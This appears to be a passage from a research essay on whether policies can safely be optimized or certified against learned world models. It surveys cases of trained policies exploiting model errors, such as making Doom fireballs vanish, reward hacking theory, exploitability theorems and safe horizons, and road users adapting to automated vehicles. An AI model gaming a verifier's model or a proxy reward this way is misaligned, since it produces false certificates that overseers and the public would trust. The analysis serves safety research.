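Trained policies have exploited learned world models, and even a simple policy can do it. In the best-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A policy solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

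The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. The first compressed each image into 64 numbers. The second used those numbers, the player's action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the policy using the second network in place of the game.

In early attempts, training produced a policy whose movements kept the model's monsters from firing any fireballs in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form, the policy's movements could make it vanish. Neither tactic works in the real game.

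The model draws each prediction at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
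| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The network represents the next moment as a mixture of possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. At the lowest temperature it gets stuck in one of them, and the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. A policy trained this way doesn't learn to dodge and does slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a higher temperature the monsters fire again, and a movement that cancels a fireball in one game may fail in the next, so the policy has to learn to dodge. If the temperature is too high, the model's game becomes too erratic to learn much from.

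At the lowest temperature, then, the policy scored well mainly because the model left out the hazard, and any policy would have done the same. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, though Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often they occurred. They also note that the policy could read the model's internal memory, which helped the search find ways to manipulate the monsters. A capable AI could gain similar access if a verifier's world model is open to inspection.

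Scores inside the model are highest at the lowest temperatures, so they would not have led anyone to choose a temperature of 1.15. Finding the right setting took trials in the real game, where dying does no harm.

### Exploitation in simple physics tasks

The next few studies use a physics simulator as the "real" environment. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found exploitation in a task with no opponents, keeping a pole balanced upright. They trained an ensemble of networks that learned slightly different versions of the same dynamics. For each action, their algorithm used whichever network predicted the best outcome. They chose this rule to encourage exploration, but it also favours networks that are wrongly optimistic, and it picked the least accurate networks most often.

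In some of the nine configurations tested, the policy earned a high reward in the model and close to zero in the real task. One of these configurations had ten networks and no limit on how far a network's predicted return could differ from the average. It needed 5,850 steps on average to solve the task, compared with 3,300 when a tight limit excluded the outliers. The policy kept training in the real task throughout, so new data could eventually correct the model.

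A year earlier, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, had found little exploitation with a similar ensemble. Their algorithm picked a network at random for each prediction and started every imagined run from a state the robot had actually been in. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a trained policy's rewards in the model were highly correlated with its rewards in the real task. Across all their tasks, the model tended to predict less reward than the policy actually earned.

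They attribute this to keeping the imagined runs short. Single-step runs gave much of the benefit, and the best results with the hopping robot came from gradually lengthening the runs from 1 step to 15. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the policy less well, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The theory was more pessimistic, since their bound on the loss from short imagined runs, taken literally, implies that the model shouldn't be used at all. The bound justified using the model only after they had measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data.

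Short runs protect training because the policy keeps returning to real states. A verifier can't rely on this because a certificate for 1,000 steps has to cover every state the vehicle could reach in that time, including states nobody has recorded.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner that generates five short action sequences, improves each one using the world model, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. They compared predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small gaps. They attribute this to the short horizon and constant replanning, and caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

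The search was also very light. This version of the planner evaluates the model 75 times per step, while an older planner in the same comparison does so 120,000 times. The newer planner averaged only 147 points out of 1,000 on this task, so the model had little reward to mispredict. The result is good evidence that a planner can use a learned model without exploiting it, but weak evidence about what a much more intensive search would do.

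### Penalties for uncertainty

Most remedies rely on disagreement within an ensemble. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to differ where they are thin. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. Suppose λ is 1, plan A has a predicted reward of 100 and an uncertainty of 30, and plan B has a predicted reward of 80 and an uncertainty of 2. Plan B is preferred because its penalised score is 78, while plan A's is 70. If the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which the model could overestimate the reward, a plan's actual reward is never lower than its penalised score, and a search gains nothing from the model's errors.

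MOReL, from the same year, sets a threshold on the model's uncertainty. If a step in an imagined run exceeds it, the run moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which has a very low reward. The policy therefore learns to stay where the model has data. A verifier could use the same method and count the absorbing state as a violation of the specification.

Both methods fail if u is small where the model is wrong. Suppose plan C has a predicted reward of 95 and a true reward of 10, but the networks agree, so u is only 1. C then scores 94 and beats both A and B. The search can still exploit errors that the networks share, because the penalty is large only where they disagree.

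Networks that model people's reactions are likely to share errors. In the motorway example, every network trained on the log would learn the same misleading figure for how many drivers yield. Disagreement between the networks can reveal a shortage of data, but not a hidden cue between drivers or a future change in their habits.

Spieler and Behnke measured how well an ensemble's disagreement about the long-term value of a situation tracks the actual error in that value when a simulated dog learns to run. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.68 when a trained policy or a standard planner chose the actions, and 0.46 when their own planner, which penalises disagreement, chose them. One would expect a lower correlation if the penalty steers the planner away from the errors that disagreement reveals, but a single task can't establish this.

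Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that a cautious policy also collects no data about the uncertain situations it avoids, so the model stays wrong there. They train a second policy to seek out uncertain states from which the main policy should be able to recover. The second policy controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode, and only the main policy is used after training. This improved results in simulated movement, navigation and manipulation. On a street, the second policy would seek out pedestrians whose reactions the model cannot reliably predict.

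### Asking people which prediction looks real

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to repair the model without collecting any new data from the environment. Someone compares two imagined transitions and says which is more physically realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives the preferred one a higher probability. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions, the training assumes that

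P(the person prefers transition 0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁))

People comparing imagined routes have to be asked which is more realistic. In one example, an imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by cutting through a wall. Someone asked which route is better might well choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error.

RENEW asks most often about situations in which an ensemble disagrees. The table shows the share of moves that models of two mazes predicted correctly, before and after training on 1,600 comparisons:

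| Maze | Before | Situations chosen at random | Situations chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Building a model from scratch using comparisons takes a lot of data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million comparisons to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 recorded transitions.

A program that knew the true rules stood in for the human judges, so the method still needs a test with people, who make mistakes. The main results also cover prediction errors, not how a policy trained in the repaired model performs. In the smaller maze, 2.8 per cent of moves were still wrong, and a planner may need only one wall that the model wrongly lets it walk through to exploit the model. Choosing questions by disagreement also leaves shared errors uncorrected, and people can help only with errors that look wrong to them.

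### Robot policies in video world models

Since 2025, many researchers have trained or tested robot policies in networks that generate video of what the robot's actions would lead to. These models tend to show actions succeeding more often than they really do. In one example from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the video shows a successful grasp where the real attempt fails, so training in the model would reward a failure. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploitation of the simulator the central risk of this kind of training.

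Training in video models has nevertheless produced real improvements. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and started from a policy that had seen one demonstration of each task. Each method could use 2,500 runs in the actual environment for each group of tasks:

| Training | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 40.5% | 13.8% |
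| In the actual environment | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| In a video model (WMPO, an earlier method) | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| In a video model (WoVR) | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WoVR starts some imagined runs near critical moments, such as states in which the current policy has failed, so errors have less time to build up. It also updates the model halfway through with 1,000 runs of the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks because its model was less reliable. That is plausible, but WMPO's lack of improvement doesn't show that its policy exploited the model.

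Training in learned world models has also improved policies on physical robots. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, because human demonstrations contain too few failures to learn from. Training in the resulting video model raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65 per cent. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also trained robots in a learned video model, and found that it prepared policies for the real world better than a hand-built simulator did.

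Several of the newest methods limit how far the policy relies on the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined runs for signs of hallucination and uses the scores in training. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) shortens the imagined runs and uses fewer of them when the model seems unreliable. This method reached 80.0 per cent success on two physical tasks, but the paper warns that policies can exploit a model even while the model is being updated. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) uses imagined outcomes only to rank a fixed set of candidate actions, and the policy then learns from real runs.

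Other studies use video models to evaluate finished policies, which is closer to what a verifier does. An early one, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), found that a video model ranked policies correctly even though it did not reliably show realistic contact with objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported the strongest result, a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies run through the same 90 sessions. *ProWorld* (2026) let three policies react to the generated video as it unfolded and found a correlation of 0.95 with real success.

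A world model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be too optimistic. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats correlation as a key measure of such evaluators, but a model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate would have a perfect correlation. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed failed grasps as completed. The line it fitted to their predictions implies a predicted success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that never succeeds. Its own model cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and removed nearly all of the overall bias.

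These comparisons all used existing policies, none of them optimized against the evaluating model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that exploits an error in the simulator. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluation in a model counts as evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

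### Lost reward and false certificates

Only the Doom game contains agents that act against the policy, and its monsters follow a fixed program that doesn't change as the policy improves. The other experiments involve poles, pendulums, simulated bodies, mazes and objects on a table. They measure reward, task success or prediction error. None verifies a policy against a safety specification, so none shows how often a certificate would be false.

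Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention one case with a human victim, in which a Cruise robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person. This vital omission from the vehicle's model doesn't mean that training had selected a policy because it exploited the omission.

The Doom scores suggest what a direct measurement might look like. Suppose the specification requires an average survival of more than 750 steps, and a verifier checks only the score in the model. At temperatures of 0.10 and 0.50, it would wrongly certify policies that score over 2,000 in the model but under 200 in the real game. At 1.00 and 1.15, it would certify the policies correctly. At 1.30, it would wrongly reject a policy that scores 732 in the model but narrowly passes in the real game with 753.

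However, a specification for average performance is lenient. Most safety specifications concern rare events, and a policy can earn nearly all the available reward while occasionally doing something disastrous. If a policy caused a serious accident once in 1,000 runs, 540 trials like those in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* would probably include none.

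## Can an imperfect world model be safe to optimize against?

Experiments can show that a policy exploited one particular model, but not whether a better model would be safe from every search. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, treats this as a mathematical question. Write J_real(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average in reality, and J_model(π) for its average total in the world model. The reward for each state and action is the same in both. Only the probabilities of what happens next differ. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

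J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π) < J_model(π′)

An engineer who switches from π to π′ because it scores higher in the model then ends up with a worse policy.

World models do sometimes rank a worse policy above a better one. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) measures each such reversal by the gap between the policies' real success rates, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts as a small error. The world model tested in that paper accurately ranked eight versions of a policy.

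### Why most errors reverse some pair

Suppose the best possible policy scores 100 and the worst scores 0, both in reality and in the model. A third policy scores 60 in reality but 80 in the model. A vehicle that chooses at random before each journey, following the best policy with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise, scores 70 on average in both. It ranks above the third policy in reality but below it in the model, so the pair is reversed. A mixture like this can be built whenever the model misplaces a policy on the scale from worst to best. If the model and reality have different best policies, those two policies already form a reversed pair.

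Nobody would build a vehicle that tosses such a coin. The paper's main theorem therefore covers policies that choose their action from the current state alone. It has four conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions.
- The set of available policies contains an open subset. This means that it includes a policy whose action probabilities the engineer can all nudge slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.
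- Neither the model nor reality is trivial, which would mean giving every policy the same score.
- The model and reality are not equivalent, which would mean ranking every pair of policies the same way, ties included.

Under these conditions, the model always ranks some worse policy above a better one. Two rankings can differ without such a reversal if one only ties policies that the other separates. An engineer would be happy with a simplified model that treats some policies as equal when one is slightly better, as long as it never puts the worse one ahead, but the theorem rules out such a model.

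The paper doesn't rule out a model that gets the numbers wrong but still ranks every policy correctly. In one of its examples, mixing the true probabilities with 30 per cent uniform noise didn't change the order of the policies compared.

The proof concerns small changes to a policy. Suppose a vehicle brakes beside the parked vans with probability p and at the crossing with probability q, and the score measures safety. In reality, raising p by one percentage point adds 3 to the score and raising q by one percentage point adds 1. In the model, each change adds 1. The model correctly scores more braking as safer in both places. But if the vehicle brakes one percentage point less often beside the vans and two percentage points more often at the crossing, the real score falls by 1 (−3 + 2) while the model's score rises by 1 (−1 + 2).

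The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises with each action probability. If the two gradients point in different directions at any policy in the open subset, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Reversed pairs can be avoided only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction throughout the subset. The researchers prove that the model and reality then rank all policies identically. They use the fact that a policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so a relationship that holds throughout any small region holds everywhere.

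Limiting the search to good policies does not help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies that score within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

However, the theorem doesn't cover a set of fully deterministic policies, since a finite world has only finitely many of them. It also doesn't generally apply to a controller with fewer adjustable numbers than the world has states, because an engineer can't adjust such a controller's behaviour in each state separately. Reversed pairs may well exist in these cases too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

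### Wrong rewards and wrong models

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already studied the opposite problem, in which the dynamics are right but the reward is wrong. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They proved the same theorem for sets of policies that contain an open subset.

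Their result for a finite set of policies is more encouraging. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. It can clean or skip each room, so it has eight policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse policy above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

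The first proxy stops being safe if the robot may also clean a room only some of the time. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days then earns 0.5 from the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0. The true scores are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy gives the worse behavior the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has a useful proxy like the first one. A policy's score is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so the score changes in proportion to the rewards. If we gradually change the true reward into its opposite, any two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The reward at the first tie is therefore a proxy that loses a distinction but reverses nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small correction to exclude cases such as a set of only two policies, where a tie would leave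 the proxy with nothing to rank.

This method fails for world models. The score does not change in proportion to the transition probabilities, because each one also affects which states come later. Probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1, so a model has no exact opposite to move towards.

The paper gives a counterexample with two states, in each of which one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy scores highest and the second lowest. So no model can do what the useful proxy did, which was to blur a distinction between policies without reversing any. The example shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't carry over to models, but it doesn't show that finite sets of policies are dangerous, since even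 a wildly wrong model ranks these three correctly. The paper leaves open which finite sets have imperfect models that reverse no rankings.

If an engineer is choosing from a short list of policies whose real scores are all at least 2 points apart, a model that predicts each score to within less than 1 point will rank them correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that a new plan replaces the current one only if its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model's error. In tests on small simulated worlds, the rule cut the share of harmful changes from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent.

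They also prove that a model's accuracy does not by itself determine whether it is safe to use. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two plans with nearly equal values. But a model can be as wrong as possible about the next state and still give every plan its exact value, for instance if it always gets the colour of the next van wrong and the colour doesn't affect any plan's value.

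### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

A designer may not mind tiny reversals. To limit their size, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the simulation lemma, a result that goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It limits how far a policy's score in the model can be from its score in reality. The symbols are:

- δ is the model's worst one-step error. For a given state and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. δ is the largest such error over all states and actions.
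- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. This is equivalent to a journey that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step.
- h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, the average length of such a journey in steps. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so no policy can score more than h.
- ε is the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, in units of reward. It is not an error rate, as it was in the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues.

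Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the strongest possible version. Their proof tracks how much probability the model and reality still share. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the shared probability remains shared, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left. Adding up the rewards that the rest could affect gives

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

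With h = 100 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most about 50 points out of 100. The older version, h(h − 1)δ, gives 99. Lobel and Parr also note that the policy that scores highest in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this bound.

A model is ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the simulation lemma keeps every error at or below ε, no such pair exists. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

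H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Up to an effective horizon of H steps, the model reverses no pair by more than ε, whatever set of policies the engineer allows.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 allows 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.0001 allows 101. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 therefore lengthens the horizon by a factor of only about ten. For a vehicle that acts ten times a second, the safe horizon rises from 1.1 to 10.1 seconds.

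The gain is this small because the tolerance stays at 1 point while the maximum score grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerated reversals of up to 10 per cent of the maximum score, the same improvement would extend the horizon from 12 steps to 1,112.

Actual reversals can be far smaller than the bound. In two of the paper's three-state examples, both with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. But both models were very inaccurate, with δ above 0.6, so the bounds were inevitably weak.

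Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed earlier, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, that when a model is learned from limited data, planning over a horizon shorter than the true one can produce a better policy.

### From rankings to certificates

Certifying a policy means comparing it with a limit, not with another policy. Suppose the specification allows one collision per million hours, and the model wrongly ranks a policy that causes a collision every 10 million hours above one that causes a collision every 20 million. Both policies are still acceptable. Conversely, a model that halves every policy's collision rate ranks them all correctly, so it isn't exploitable in the paper's sense, but it will falsely certify any policy whose real rate is between one and two times the limit.

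The gradient argument does apply to certificates if some policy exactly meets the limit both in the model and in reality. In the braking example, such a policy could brake slightly less beside the vans and slightly more at the crossing, so that it would pass in the model but fail on the street.

Even within the safe horizon, a policy may be quite unsafe. The paper's example proving that its formula is tight shows this if the bad state is a crash. A vehicle has two actions and earns 1 point per step until it crashes. In reality, the first action is always safe and the second causes a crash with probability δ, but the model swaps these risks. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always taking the first action actually earns 11 points and always taking the second earns 10. The model reverses this ranking, and the designer has agreed to tolerate the 1-point difference. But the policy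 that looks best in the model crashes on one journey in 11, and the model predicts none of these crashes.

It would make more sense to bound the chance of a violation directly. If δ bounds the model's error per step, the real chance of a collision over n steps is at most the model's chance plus nδ. If the model predicts no collisions over 1,000 steps, engineers need a δ of one in a million to guarantee a real chance of at most one in 1,000. For an absolute specification, such as never touching a person, no δ above zero is small enough, because the model could still be omitting a case where contact happens. A sound overapproximation can support an absolute guarantee, but it need not assign any probabilities, so it may have no δ to measure.

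The theorem also proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimizer will find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the one the optimizer started from. By that definition, a world model is exploited only if the policy chosen in it does worse on the street than the one already in use.

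More powerful optimization does not always increase exploitation of a world model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer to a sampling planner increased this exploitation.

By contrast, the simulation lemma's bound covers every policy, so it holds no matter how many candidates an optimizer tries, provided that engineers know δ.

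### Measuring the worst error

Because δ is a worst case, one badly predicted situation sets it for the whole model. In the motorway example, the model predicts that 87 per cent of following drivers will yield, but only 55 per cent do. If a single step decides whether the driver yields, δ is at least 0.32. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then under three steps, even if the model predicts everything else perfectly.

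Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how many trials it would take to bound a model's worst error if every action could be tested in every state. Their test worlds have 16 states and four actions, or 64 combinations. The formula requires about 98,000 trials of each combination, or 6.3 million in total, to get a fitted model's worst error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Getting it below 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many trials but makes the safe horizon only about ten times as long. The number of trials doesn't depend on how many plans the optimizer later compares.

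On a street, those trials would have to include every dangerous action in every situation. Recordings of ordinary driving can't replace the trials, because the recordings don't show what follows an action that nobody took. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) likewise attribute the false predictions of video world models to gaps in data coverage. They could adapt a model to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 real runs, but such runs improve the model without establishing how large its worst error is.

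A bound can also use the average error in the situations that one policy reaches, instead of the worst error anywhere. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove such a bound for a simulator of human workers. They had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two people in Cairo over chat in buying parts and assembling desk lamps, then built a simulation of the workers, the shops and the city from the transcripts. Under their bound, the difference between an agent's real and simulated scores is at most the highest possible score multiplied by the sum of the average errors at each step.

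Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate those errors, so their bound has no numerical value. Doing so would take much more data. Technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 85 per cent. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects the size of theirs.

Errors about shops that the workers never visited are harder still, and none of the researchers' checks measures them. When agents worked without hints, about a third of the simulator's log entries that named a business named at least one that nobody had dealt with in the real project.

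### When people remember

The theorem and the safe horizon both compare two fixed sets of probabilities. A pedestrian who has learned that the vehicle always stops may step out where a newcomer would wait, even if the camera sees the same scene. To keep the probabilities fixed, the modeller has to include the pedestrian's memory in the state.

This makes the model much larger. If she remembers whether the vehicle stopped in each of her last ten encounters, there are 1,024 possible memories for every original state. In the test world with 16 states, Zhu and colleagues' formula would require about 3.7 trillion trials instead of 6.3 million to get the worst error below 0.01. A model that grouped similar memories would require far fewer trials, but only if people respond the same way to all the memories in a group. Ahmed and Khalil use the entire history as the state, which covers any kind of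 memory, but then no state recurs within a run.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead extends the theory of performative prediction by letting the transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) also lets the probabilities depend on their previous values, which allows for people adjusting gradually. In both versions, a δ measured under the old policy does not bound the model's error under the new one.

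## What changes when other agents adapt to the AI or try to defeat it?

People who remember how a vehicle has behaved around them can use that to get ahead of it or block it. A world model therefore has to cover people who only react to what the vehicle is doing, people who have learned its policy and exploit it, and people who want the vehicle to fail.

Let r be the rule by which a person responds to the vehicle, and L(π, r) the real probability that the policy π violates the specification when she follows that rule. What a certificate has to bound depends on the person:

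- If she only reacts, it is L(π, r₀), where r₀ is the same for every policy.
- If she adapts, it is L(π, r*(π)), where r*(π) is her best response, the rule that serves her own interests best against π.
- If she is hostile, it is the maximum of L(π, r) over every r in R, the set of rules she is able to follow.

Engineers need to learn r₀ only once, although missing data and hidden cues can make even that hard. To predict a person's best response, they also need to know what she wants and what she believes about the policy, and they have to recalculate the response for each policy. Performative prediction takes such shifts in behaviour as given and does not model what people want. If the person is hostile, engineers don't need probabilities for her behaviour, but they do need to know everything she could do.

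A pedestrian's best response can change abruptly even if her preferences stay the same. Suppose she will accept an injury risk of up to one in ten million to save ten seconds. If stepping out in front of a human driver carries a risk of one in a million, she always waits, but she always steps out if she believes an automated vehicle has cut that risk to one in 100 million. A log of human driving would therefore never show her stepping out.

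A change in how often people step out can greatly affect a safety certificate, even if the vehicle copes well with each person who does. If people step out in one of every 1,000 encounters with human drivers but in half of their encounters with the vehicle, it faces 500 times as many such cases as expected from the log. A collision rate calculated from the log could then be too low by a factor of 500.

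A model that predicts past behaviour well therefore offers little protection when other agents adapt. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) defines a model's risk as its average error over the situations it meets in use. As with the policy that often merges tightly, this average depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose the model is completely wrong (an error of 1) in one situation in 10,000 and perfect in the rest, so its average error is 0.0001. Drivers who discover that this situation gets them priority might bring it about in one encounter in 20, which raises the average to 0.05. Someone who wants the vehicle to fail and can create the situation at will raises it to 1. The error can rise this way even if nobody optimizes the policy against the model, because other people are now choosing the situations.

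### Road users who take advantage of caution

Dalrymple and colleagues base their concern about more aggressive drivers on a 2020 survey. The 998 drivers surveyed, in China and South Korea, reported a greater overall intention to bully machine drivers than human ones. Intentions are weak evidence of what people do on the road, but researchers can now also examine recordings.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of a nearby human-driven car, all from 25,906 scenarios recorded by Waymo's vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars, and the difference persisted at similar speeds. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68.0 per cent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 51.8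 per cent of the rest. A world model fitted to how human drivers treat each other would therefore overestimate how much room they leave when cutting in front of a Waymo.

The drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Either way, the world model would need to reproduce the shorter gaps. But Alhuraish and colleagues also note that a Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may create the openings. Gaps under 5 metres were actually rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 per cent against 14.4 per cent. The data are from 2021, so they cannot show whether drivers have since become bolder.

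Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, reached a more hopeful result from the same source. They looked for social dilemmas, in which cooperation makes traffic safer overall but lets others exploit a cooperative driver. Among 7,636 lane changes, they found that the driver changing lanes faced a dilemma in about 4 per cent and the driver behind in about 11 per cent. When they simulated repeated encounters using their estimated payoffs, cooperation increased whatever the share of automated vehicles. They present this mainly as a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

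Unlike those two studies, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) follows the same drivers over time. In its driving simulations, an autonomous car tried to make people slow down. By their final encounter, online participants chose to pass the car instead of yielding significantly more often than at the start. Thirty in-person drivers also got further along the road. They had learned what the car was doing and worked around it, so a model fitted to their first encounters would have overestimated the car's influence.

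People's beliefs about a vehicle can affect their behaviour as much as its movements do. Chung and colleagues describe a field experiment in which drivers treated automated vehicles differently only when they could recognise them as automated. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* reports that drivers in a simulator also responded differently depending on whether the automated vehicle yielded, refused to yield or reacted to them.

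The evidence on how pedestrians respond to automated vehicles is mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews a field study in which most people who met an apparently driverless car stepped out in front of it without hesitation, though they took more care if it drove aggressively. Another observation of real streets found that pedestrians behaved no differently than around human-driven cars. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more caution around automated vehicles. The researchers trained separate pedestrian models on near-misses with automated and human-driven vehicles. The modelled pedestrians reacted faster to automated vehicles, crossed more slowly in front of them and yielded to them more often. The yielding rates come from encounters the models generated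 rather than street counts, and the automated vehicle carried conspicuous sensors, which may have made people wary.

Incentives probably explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (2022), people took advantage of automated vehicles more when these posed less risk than human drivers did. Averages can also hide a minority who behave more aggressively. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022) found no overall difference in how aggressively people treated the two kinds of vehicle, but drivers with an aggressive style were more likely to take advantage of the automated one. A certificate about rare collisions depends heavily on how such drivers behave.

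### Can a vehicle that always yields get anywhere?

If pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields, they can keep pushing in front of it, and it may never get through a crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a remedy from game theory. In their model, the vehicle and the pedestrian approach a crossing point and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Whoever yields loses time, and if neither yields, both receive a larger penalty. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. Each still keeps some chance of not yielding, because a pedestrian has no reason to yield to a vehicle that is certain to yield.

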